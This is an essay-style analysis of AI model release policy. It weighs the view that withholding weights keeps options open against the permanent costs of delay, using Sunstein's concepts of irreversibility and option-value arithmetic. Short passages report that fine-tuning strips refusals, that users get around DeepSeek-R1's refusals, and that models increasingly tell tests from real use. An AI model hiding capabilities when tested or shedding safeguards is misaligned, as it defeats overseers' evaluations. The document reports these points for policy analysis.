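# Irreversible costs of delaying access to capable AI systems

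## Restricting access to AI and the argument that it keeps options open

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Some companies publish the model so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep it on their own servers and let people use it over the internet, sometimes blocking certain subjects or reserving the strongest version for approved customers. A common argument for the more cautious choices is that a developer can relax a restriction later but can never take back a release. Critics answer that delay also does permanent damage, because people die who would have lived with earlier access, research goes undone, and firms or countries lose positions they do not win back.

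The dispute has become public. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a free download from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors a more cautious approach.

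### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that these numbers let a model turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training them is expensive, and anyone who obtains a copy avoids that expense. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

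The term "open weights" is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, point out that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can then alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The weights matter most for control, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) and so remove the refusals its developer trained in. License terms give the developer only weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license forbade it.

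Publishing a model also does not automatically make it usable. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open-weight models, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 upfront, not including servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer. So the benefits of a weight release go first to people who have the hardware or can pay someone else to host the model.

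Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests too. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, notes that this lets a provider filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and cut users off. For example, OpenAI (2024) reported that it worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. If those groups had been running downloaded copies on their own machines, OpenAI would not have seen them.

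This control has drawbacks for users. A hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, and the provider may see sensitive material that customers type in. Users who run a downloaded copy avoid both problems.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is small. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The paper names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese.

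### The ladder of restrictions

A restriction, in this dispute, is any measure that delays or narrows access to a model that already exists. Restrictions vary in degree, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the usual way of arranging them to Irene Solaiman, who described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with some control given up at each point.

Under the mildest restriction, everyone may use the hosted model, but the provider blocks requests on some subjects. Anthropic, for instance, runs automated checks for queries about hacking and biological weapons, and can close the accounts that send them.

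Trusted access goes further by giving vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. In June 2026, under pressure from the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each limited a new model to a small group of approved partners, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Özcan and colleagues propose a version for science, in which only credentialed researchers may download the weights. Their precedents are medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet applicants before sharing data. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

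Staged release widens access step by step. The standard case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019. OpenAI feared it might help people write phishing emails, so it published a small version first, larger ones over time, and the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said developers typically release research papers and the broad architecture first, then an API, and then the weights. The stages can be short. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and uploaded the full weights on July 27, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

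*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a form of staged release in which selected defenders receive a model first and the public receives it after a fixed period. This head start helps only if the defenders finish putting protections in place before the public release and before attackers get a comparable model another way.

Under the strictest form of restriction, the developer withholds the weights and offers only hosted access, or no access, for as long as it sees fit. Some authors accept that this may be permanent. Özcan and colleagues write that a model which "cannot be released safely" must not be released at all.

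Real policies combine these rungs. On December 3, 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known for open-weight models, published a policy under which, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for hosted service no longer implies approval for open weights. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), gives the details. DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the protections that its servers normally add, since those do not travel with the weights. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and in each area DeepSeek sorts the model into one of three tiers:

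- A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model goes through routine evaluation, after which DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the frontier, needs a further analysis of how close it comes to certain red lines.
- A model at or beyond the frontier stays closed unless that analysis shows a sufficient, documented margin of safety.

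Guancha noticed the next day that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear how firmly the company stands behind it.

### Delaying access and delaying development

Withholding a finished model differs from delaying the training of a new one, though people who argue for "slowing down AI" often mean both. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches human intent), according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he notes in a passage of his essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei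 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Postponing training, unlike withholding a finished model, does not deprive anyone of a tool they could already be using. It delays a future model whose abilities are still unknown, and the most immediate harm is to the company's competitive position. In the meantime, there are no new weights for anyone to steal.

When a company withholds a model it has trained, it has already spent most of the money and the model works. The people shut out immediately start to miss whatever good it could do them, and the experience of those with access gives some idea of how much that is. The restriction also opens a gap between insiders and everyone else, because the developer and its chosen partners can keep using the model. Because the weights exist, they can be stolen. The objection from delay is mainly about withholding trained models. Some of its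 claims also apply to pauses in development, but the losses would have to be estimated again.

### The argument for restricting first

The case for restriction that rests on keeping options open has four premises.

1. Nobody can undo a release of weights.
2. A developer or a government can lift a restriction later.
3. Waiting brings better knowledge of the risks, or better defenses against them.
4. Waiting causes little loss that is permanent.

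The conclusion is that a decision-maker in doubt should restrict first and relax later.

Under premises 1 and 2, a company that waits a year can still publish, but one that publishes today cannot reverse that decision next year. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open option value. The option is worth having only if people learn or build something during the year, which is premise 3. Otherwise the company faces the same decision as before and has lost a year. Premise 4 is that waiting does limited harm. If waiting were ruinous, keeping the choice open would not justify it.

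Withers gave an early statement of premise 1 in April 2024, when he replied to a US government consultation on open weights for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He wrote that release is "effectively irreversible" because nobody can recall the weights if new techniques or tools later bring out dangerous abilities. A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still miss what others will get out of it a year later. For example, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that users found after release that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material, and the model kept circulating even after its withdrawal. However, Withers adds that the effect of any one set of published weights fades as stronger models come out, which suggests that the copies last longer than the extra danger they bring.

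OpenAI gave the reasoning for premise 2 when it released GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API. The company said that it was hard to predict how people would use the model, and that it felt safer to start with access it could broaden over time than with a release it could not adjust. OpenAI's 2024 comment to the same consultation argues for premise 3 by analogy with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly withhold the details until the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI suggested that a developer with a dangerous model could similarly limit access and warn infrastructure operators, which would give them time and a reason to prepare.

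*Beyond the Binary* takes the argument furthest. Open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues write, "come with no undo button". They want developers to open models in proportion to demonstrated safety, and they hope that today's choices will not rule out safe openness later. In their account, waiting gives institutes time to agree on tests and thresholds. It also gives researchers time to improve safeguards built into the weights, such as training models to resist tampering or erasing dangerous knowledge, although the report concedes that these methods are at an early stage. Governments can use the time to set up teams to detect AI-assisted attacks and to tighten the screening of materials for biological weapons.

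The argument also appeals to Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models. The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible, and that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. But it adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will be out of date by the time they can use it.

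Premise 4 gets much less attention in these statements. The best support for it is that restriction is rarely total. OpenAI stresses that its free and low-cost hosted services spread the benefits of AI widely while the weights stay private. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in work that the MAIAM paper summarizes, recommended staged and gated release for the most capable models, arguing that these methods preserve many of the aims of open source. If most people can get most of the benefit through a website, delaying publication of the weights may do little harm. But this defense covers only milder restrictions, and doesn't help people whose subject the provider blocks or who aren't on the list of trusted partners.

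### The objection from delay

The objection denies premise 4 and casts doubt on premise 2, but it does not dispute premise 1. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favor of open models, grants that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

The objection to premise 4 is that delay has several kinds of cost. Some are forgone benefits, as when a small firm works more slowly for six months than it would have with access. Others are permanent losses, most clearly a death that earlier access would have prevented. Still others are lasting shifts, which delay causes and which remain after access is granted, as when a research group breaks up or customers settle with a rival. The AI Frontiers commentary is mostly about such a shift. It warns that if companies always keep open models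 behind the closed frontier, every user and researcher will come to depend on a few large firms that they can neither inspect nor control.

Premise 2 is open to doubt because the power to lift a restriction does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Whoever lifts it may be blamed if things go wrong and get little credit if they go well. OpenAI said of the government's approval process in June 2026 that it should not become the long-term default, which suggests that it thought this could happen. Because models keep improving, a company can also release last year's model as promised while withholding this year's, and do the same every year. Users without access then never catch up, even though each restriction is temporary.

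The objection has a weak form and a strong form, and people on both sides switch between them. The weak form is that delay has costs and an honest decision has to count them. The asymmetry remains, because publishing still closes off a choice that waiting leaves open. A defender of restriction can accept the weak form and still restrict access wherever the gain from waiting is larger than the cost. But counting the costs changes how long the wait should last and which users should be exempt.

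The strong form of the objection holds that restriction also has irreversible effects, so irreversibility cannot be a reason to prefer one option over the other. Restriction is then no longer the safe default, and the decision depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side. Commey's model of release policy subtracts a one-time loss from the value of each policy to represent harm that persists. In the baseline, that loss is positive for open weights and zero for controlled access, but Commey allows that controlled access can also carry such losses, for instance through political capture or a breach at the provider, and varies the figure. The strong form of the objection implies that the loss for controlled access should be well above zero.

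Weighing permanent losses on both sides can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that releasing such models would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The author still thinks the benefits would be larger, because open models reduce greater dangers later, especially the loss of human control over AI. The author would not campaign for release, but thinks that people worried about those greater dangers should not campaign against it either.

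A single real cost of delay is enough to establish the weak form of the argument, and few defenders of restriction would deny that there is one. The strong form needs much more evidence. It holds only if waiting causes permanent losses comparable to the harm a release might do, or if restrictions seldom end in practice.

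## Two meanings of "irreversible"

People on both sides of this dispute call the other side's policy irreversible, often without explaining what they mean. Environmental scientists often don't define the word either. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 articles that relied on the words "irreversible" or "reversible" and found that about three quarters never defined them.

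In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) tries to sort out the meanings of "irreversible". He starts with the problem that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, people go without that oil for five years, and no later decision can change that. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can't get that afternoon back either. Every delay is irreversible in this sense, however harmless, so calling a delay in access to AI irreversible adds little to an argument unless the speaker also says what kind of loss it causes.

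### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

According to Sunstein, people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two ideas in mind. The first comes from economics. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority that must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what each choice is worth. The authority can still allow logging next year if it waits, but it cannot bring the forest back once it has been cut. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should count losing the option to preserve the forest as a cost of logging.

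Fisher later gave three general conditions under which a reversible alternative has an extra value, called its option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Sunstein calls the additional amount worth paying to keep the reversible alternative open an irreversibility premium. The case for restricting AI models has the same structure. Publishing the weights corresponds to felling the forest, and keeping the model on the developer's servers corresponds to leaving the forest standing.

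The second meaning comes from environmental ethics. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something unique that no sum of money or other good can replace. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable. People often trade them against other goods; parents, for example, take some precautions for their children and skip others. So the second meaning doesn't imply any particular policy, and is mainly a warning against treating certain losses as ordinary.

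The two ideas can lead to opposite decisions. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) extends them to public health, with the overuse of antibiotics as one example. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may save a patient, whom nothing could replace, but heavy use breeds resistance and leaves later doctors with fewer drugs that work. Under a rule that protected only future options, doctors would withhold antibiotics too often.

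### Irreversible harms on all sides

Sunstein mainly warns that every option in a decision may cause irreversible harm. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions preserves the chance of a milder climate, but the money spent on the cuts cannot be recovered, and a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks. Fisher concluded that in the abstract it is unclear whether uncertainty about the climate is a reason to spend sooner or later. The answer depends on how likely and how large the losses from each option are.

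American judges meet the same difficulty when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops a project until the court has heard the full case. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the precautionary approach as giving something up to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. For years some appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and that they should grant an injunction. Even these courts made an exception where the injunction itself would cause irreparable harm. In one example, an order against using a logging road would keep workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

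The exception matters for AI because a freeze is safe only if little gets worse during it. Patients' diseases continue to progress while a developer withholds a model useful for medical research, but much less gets worse if the model only speeds up office work.

Sunstein also says that waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose very little by it, which is close to premise 4 of the argument for restriction. He was criticizing governments that put off protecting the climate, whereas a developer that waits to publish is taking the protective step. His remark is therefore not an objection to restriction itself, but the condition still applies to anyone who proposes to wait. He adds that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. With AI models, it falls on the people the restriction shuts out, who usually have no part in the decision.

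### What the two precautionary principles would advise

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns these ideas into two rules for regulators. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, a regulator facing an irreversible harm without information about its size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

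Under the first principle, a developer that is unsure what its new model can do would keep the weights private, let outsiders use the hosted version and accept some losses while testers work. Waiting is worthwhile only while there is something to learn from it, so the principle gives little support for waiting longer once the tests are finished, or if nobody is running any. It also leaves open how much to give up for this flexibility, which Sunstein says depends on the details.

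The second principle concerns the size of the possible harm, so it can justify waiting even when further tests would teach little. A developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic would have reason to withhold the weights even if it thought this unlikely. The principle would give no further reason to withhold a model that could at most help people write spam. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should never release a model they cannot release safely. Their argument depends on something like this second principle, because the option to release a model later has no value if nobody will ever use it.

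Both principles can also support release. Suppose a criminal group already has a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and the hospitals' technicians are waiting for access to a similar one. The worst case then includes an attack that earlier access would have stopped. Sunstein argues more generally that a precautionary principle may both require and forbid the same measure on safety grounds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

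### One test for four kinds of loss

Sunstein distinguishes losses that limit later choices from losses that are bad in themselves. The objection from delay covers forgone benefits, permanent losses and lasting shifts. Applying Sunstein's distinction to restrictions on AI adds a fourth category, the lost option, which is a choice that nobody can make any more. A permanent loss may or may not limit later choices.

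Both terms can apply to the same delay. When a medicine arrives late, patients who were ill for longer than necessary have forgone a benefit, and those who died have suffered a permanent loss.

A restriction causes a loss of options if fewer choices are open after the developer or government lifts it than were open before it began. Only choices about the technology count, such as who may use it, who builds it, who studies it and on what terms. Otherwise the test would be useless, because every death would count as a loss of options.

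If a patient dies during a delay and would have lived with earlier access, the loss is permanent, but the developer can still publish the model, host it or withhold it. Sunstein similarly treats deaths from air pollution as a more serious harm because nobody can bring the victims back.

A discovery made two years late resembles the Alaskan oil. Once people have it, they can do everything with it that they could have done two years earlier, and the forgone benefit is two years of its use. If the discovery is a treatment, it would have saved lives in those two years, and the loss of those lives is permanent.

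A company that loses its customers is harder to classify. Suppose a government makes a developer hold back a product for a year, and its customers sign with a rival. Afterwards the company can sell to anyone it likes, but it has to win those customers back. The shift is lasting, but it removes a choice only if the company closes, leaving buyers with one supplier instead of two.

When customers leave a company for a rival, the rival gains. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that courts deciding on preliminary injunctions consider the lasting harm a mistaken order does to the restrained party but ignore the lasting, undeserved gain to its opponent. An assessment of a restriction that turned out to be unnecessary should include both. Lichtman also points out that the law uses "irreparable" loosely, since courts regard bankruptcy as irreparable even though some sum of money would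 usually compensate for it.

When a research group disbands, its members take other jobs and the group's shared know-how goes with them. A funder can pay for a new group, but building one takes time. Buhr and colleagues separate changes that nobody can ever reverse, such as extinction, from changes that are irreversible only relative to a period people care about. The loss of a research group is the second kind. If rebuilding the group would take four years, the loss is reversible over a career but may be irreversible over the lifetime of an AI model, which newer models overtake much sooner. Sunstein similarly suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum and asking how much reversal would cost.

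Published weights are the clearest lost option. The developer could withhold the model the day before publication and cannot do so the day after.

| Case | Are fewer choices open afterwards? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies during the delay | No | Permanent loss |
| Researchers make a discovery two years late | No | Forgone benefit |
| A company loses its customers | Only if the company closes or cannot return | Lasting shift, sometimes with a lost option |
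| A research group disbands | Yes, until someone rebuilds it | Lasting shift, with an option lost for a time |
| A developer publishes its weights | Yes, for good | Lost option |

Losing an option can be beneficial. Sunstein notes that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A laboratory that builds its work on downloaded weights also benefits because the developer cannot take them back.

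### How permanent a release is

Premise 1, that nobody can undo a release of weights, is correct as a statement about copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can pass copies on without the developer seeing it.

How long the danger lasts is a separate question. A release adds danger only to the extent that it lets attackers do things they could not do otherwise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this the marginal risk, and treats it as minimal when a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. For instance, before OpenAI published its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological weapons work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but two Chinese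 open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. On that measure, anyone who already had one of the Chinese models gained little from OpenAI's release.

As Withers noted, the danger can also fade after a release, when other models catch up. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and the gap has been shrinking, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If that pattern holds, publishing a frontier model mostly gives attackers capabilities they would have had some months later anyway. But the leading open-weight developers may stop publishing their strongest models, and then a single release could stay ahead of other open models for much longer.

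Commey gives a simple formula for the fading. It assumes that a group finds substitutes (other models or routes that give it much the same capability) at a steady rate of λ per year. The release still makes a difference to the group only if it has found no substitute, and the chance of that after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). For sophisticated attackers, Commey sets λ at 0.95, an average wait of just over a year. The probability that the release still matters to them is 39% after one year and 6% after three. Casual attackers, who would hardly look for a substitute, have a λ near zero, so the release keeps making a difference to them almost indefinitely. Commey chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them, but the formula shows that the same release can give one group a brief advantage and another a lasting one.

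The danger from a released model can fade because defenders have repaired the software flaws it could find, which makes the world safer. It can also fade because a stronger open-weight model has replaced it, in which case attackers are better equipped than before, though no longer because of the old release. A developer that compares its model only with what is already public may see each release as a small change, even when a series of them adds up to a large one.

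The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1 as a case in which better reasoning made misuse more practical, because users could still get around the model's refusals, and further training could weaken its protections more. Tests at release cannot detect the effects of later training. They may also miss dangerous abilities the model already has, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

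A release thus cannot be undone, but the danger it adds may be temporary. Harm done during that time may still be permanent, as it would be if an attacker used a newly published model to kill people before the model became obsolete. A short period of danger can therefore be enough reason to withhold a model if the worst case is a catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason if the possible harms are smaller.

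### Two claims that need separate answers

Critics of restriction sometimes answer "nobody can undo a release" with "nobody can undo a death". Both statements are true, but the first describes a choice that cannot be reversed and the second a harm that cannot be repaired. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year because they had no access to a model. At the end of that year, the developer can still publish the model or keep withholding it. The deaths count against the delay because of their number and seriousness, but they do not show that restriction closes off choices the way publication does.

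The objection from delay claims that waiting causes permanent losses, and that these may outweigh the value of keeping options open. Defenders of restriction therefore cannot answer it by repeating that waiting keeps options open. They have to estimate how many people the delay would harm, how many a release would harm, and how much the developer expects to learn in the meantime. Release may cause permanent losses too, because misuse can kill people. A calculation of option value counts the deaths from delay against each month of waiting.

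The other claim is that restriction itself removes choices, and only lasting changes can support it. It depends on whether companies, research groups and habits of open research recover after a restriction ends, which a count of deaths cannot show. A defender of restriction could reply that they do recover, or could design the restriction to preserve them, for example by giving researchers access to model weights. If they do not recover, lifting the restriction does not restore the earlier situation, and waiting has also removed an option.

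## Calculating the value of waiting when delay also has permanent costs

In 1974, the economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion as Arrow and Fisher, and called it the irreversibility effect. Someone who expects to learn more should require a larger expected benefit from an irreversible step than from a reversible one, and may be right to postpone an irreversible project even if its expected benefits exceed its costs today.

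Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a tract of land and two periods. Land developed in period one stays developed in period two. If the owner waits, the true benefits of each use become known at the start of period two, and the owner then picks the better use. An owner who ignores this coming information averages the possible benefits of each use and picks the use with the higher average. An owner who expects the information finds the better use in each possible future, then averages the benefits of those choices. The second value is never lower than the first, because the owner can choose differently depending on what the information turns out to be. Fisher calls the difference option value. He adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored the coming information.

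The same calculation works for a developer with a finished model. Suppose publishing the weights yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model proves harmful and causes a loss of 150 in the second period instead. The units can be lives, dollars or any common measure, and later benefits count as much as earlier ones.

- **Publish now.** The developer gets 10 in period one. In period two it gets 10 with a probability of 90%, worth 9, and loses 150 with a probability of 10%, worth −15. The total is 10 + 9 − 15 = 4.
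- **Wait one period.** The developer gets nothing in period one but learns whether the model is harmful. It then publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth 9.

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as publishing now, even after subtracting the whole missed benefit of 10. An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing, which is worth 0, would recommend publishing now.

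This result holds because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. If the developer could recall them at the start of period two, publishing at once would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, and waiting would be pointless. The result doesn't require a risk-averse developer, since the calculation counts gains and losses equally.

The irreversibility effect is less certain to hold when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. A seriously ill patient, for example, can't make that trade.

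### What waiting costs and what it buys

Pindyck wrote in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that with most business investments, the firm cannot recover its money but can delay the decision. Publishing a model is similar, because it can be delayed but not undone. In their 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder can wait to see how the share does, but misses any dividends it pays in the meantime. In the example, the missed dividend is the 10 that people would have gained in period one.

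Waiting loses the developer 10 but avoids an expected loss of 15, so waiting is better by 5. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

Economists measure option value in two ways. Fisher argued that the environmental economists' measure and the Dixit-Pindyck measure are formally the same, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental measure is the value of learning to someone who will wait regardless, while the Dixit-Pindyck measure is the net advantage of waiting. In the example, the first is 9 and the second is 5. The two are equal only when waiting would be better than publishing at once even if the developer expected to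 learn nothing. They differ here because publishing at once is worth 4. The costs of delay should be compared with the Dixit-Pindyck value of 5.

Waiting is better than publishing when the chance of harm is above 1 in 15, or about 6.7%, because the expected loss is then greater than the missed benefit of 10. Below that threshold, the developer should publish even though it can never take the model back. A developer who compared publishing only with never publishing would publish whenever the chance of harm was below 1 in 8, or 12.5%, which is too early if the chance is above 6.7%. If the possible loss is 15,000 instead of 150, the threshold for waiting falls to 1 in 1,500. Waiting can therefore make sense for a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, even if the developer thinks the catastrophe very unlikely.

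The benefit missed in period one includes the lives that access to the model would have saved. If counting them raises the missed benefit from 10 to 16, and the figures for period two stay the same, publishing now is worth 16 + 9 − 15 = 10. Waiting is still worth 9, so the developer should publish. Publishing now is the better choice whenever the benefit missed in period one exceeds 15.

### When a late release is worth less

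So far, delay has not reduced the model's value in period two. But suppose that research groups break up during the wait, or that users settle on a rival, so that a late release is worth only a share *s* of what it would have been. Waiting is then worth 9*s*, compared with 4 for publishing at once, so it is better only if *s* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. The developer could lose half the value of a late release and still do slightly better by waiting.

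That tolerance comes from the short horizon. Suppose the benefits continue for nine periods after the first, while the harm can still occur only once. Publishing immediately is worth 10 + 81 − 15 = 76, and waiting is worth 81*s*. Now *s* must exceed about 94% for waiting to be better, so a shift that permanently removed 7% of the value would make waiting even one period a mistake.

Delaying by one period forgoes one period's benefit, however long the technology stays in use. A lasting shift removes a share of the benefit in every later period, so a small lasting shift can add up to a larger loss than a large forgone benefit. People debating a delay should ask which of the two they mean. Persistent harm also accumulates over time. If the harmful model caused a loss of 150 in each of the nine later periods, publishing at once would be worth −44, and waiting would be better even if a late release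 were worth nothing.

AI models become outdated quickly, which limits how many periods a given model can serve. A long horizon applies only if the shift is in something that outlasts the model, such as a community of researchers or a company's hold on a market.

### When waiting teaches little

Now suppose the developer withholds the weights for a period and learns nothing. It faces the same 10% chance of harm with only one period of benefits left. Publishing late is worth 9 − 15 = −6, so the developer keeps the weights private and ends with 0, while publishing at once would have been worth 4. The delay also becomes permanent, though no one planned it, because publication was worthwhile only with the gain from period one, which is now lost.

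This case does not meet Fisher's condition that time should reduce the uncertainty. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes the same condition.

Real tests give partial information. Suppose that the developer's tests never raise a false alarm but miss some harmful models. If they would catch a harmful model 80% of the time, waiting to publish until the tests come back clean has an expected value of 9 − 3 = 6, still better than publishing at once. At a 50% detection rate, waiting is worth only 1.5. Waiting and publishing at once are equally valuable when the tests catch two harmful models in three. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A test that a model can recognize may detect less than its designers think, which would make waiting for its results less valuable.

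The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. After a clean result from tests that catch 80% of harmful models, the chance that the model is harmful falls from 10% to about 2.2%. That is below the 6.7% needed to justify another period of waiting, assuming the stakes have not changed, so the developer should publish even though the tests have not ruled out the harm.

### Irreversible effects on both sides

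In Arrow and Fisher's forest example, only logging is irreversible, since an authority that waits can always log later. Economists who study pollution have considered cases where both acting and waiting have irreversible effects, as in Pindyck's (1998) *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A government that requires power stations to install filters imposes costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait for better information. But the pollution that accumulates while it waits may last for decades, which is a reason to act now. Pindyck calls the damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit".

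Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a worked example. A government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant, either today or in ten years. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. After ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and a government that has waited will act only if it is $30. The pollutant already in the environment decays by 2% a year.

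Acting now is $0.5 billion better than never acting. But waiting saves the government $1.330 billion in expected costs, because it may never need to spend the money, and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. Pindyck then halves the rate of decay to 1%, so pollution stays in the environment longer. The expected damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act now.

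Both versions have the same uncertainty and differ only in how long the damage lasts. In the example of the AI developer, waiting avoids an expected loss of 15 but gives up 10 + 9(1 − *s*), so the share *s* has the same role as the decay rate in Pindyck's example. Pindyck also reports that when Charles Kolstad, another economist, treated both pollution and the cost of preventing it as irreversible, Kolstad could not say in general whether uncertainty was a reason to pollute more or less in the first period.

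Pindyck's model also illustrates a principle of Bernanke's. Widening the range of possible damage from $10–$30 to $0–$40 leaves the average unchanged but increases the advantage of waiting to $506 million. The increase comes entirely from the low-damage outcome, which is now more favorable, so a government that had already spent the money would regret it more. The high-damage outcome doesn't affect the timing, because the government would act in that case whether or not it had waited.

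A developer who publishes a model would regret it only if the model turned out to be harmful. Suppose that a safe model would yield 20 in period two rather than 10. The value of publishing now rises from 4 to 13 and the value of waiting rises from 9 to 18, so waiting is still better by 5. Large eventual benefits are therefore no argument against a short wait, unless the wait permanently reduces them. Otherwise, only the benefits missed during the wait count against it.

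In Pindyck's 1998 paper, greater uncertainty always favors delay, because adopting a policy commits a government to a whole future path of costs, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. Someone who favors restriction could make the same argument about publishing model weights, which is permanent, whereas withholding them for another month delays access by only a month. The comparison holds as long as that month causes no permanent loss. Pindyck himself thought his assumption that all of a policy's costs are unrecoverable might be extreme.

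A policy's costs may also persist because nobody repeals it. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility together often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. For AI, the corresponding worry is that a licensing rule will stay in force after the reasons for it have gone.

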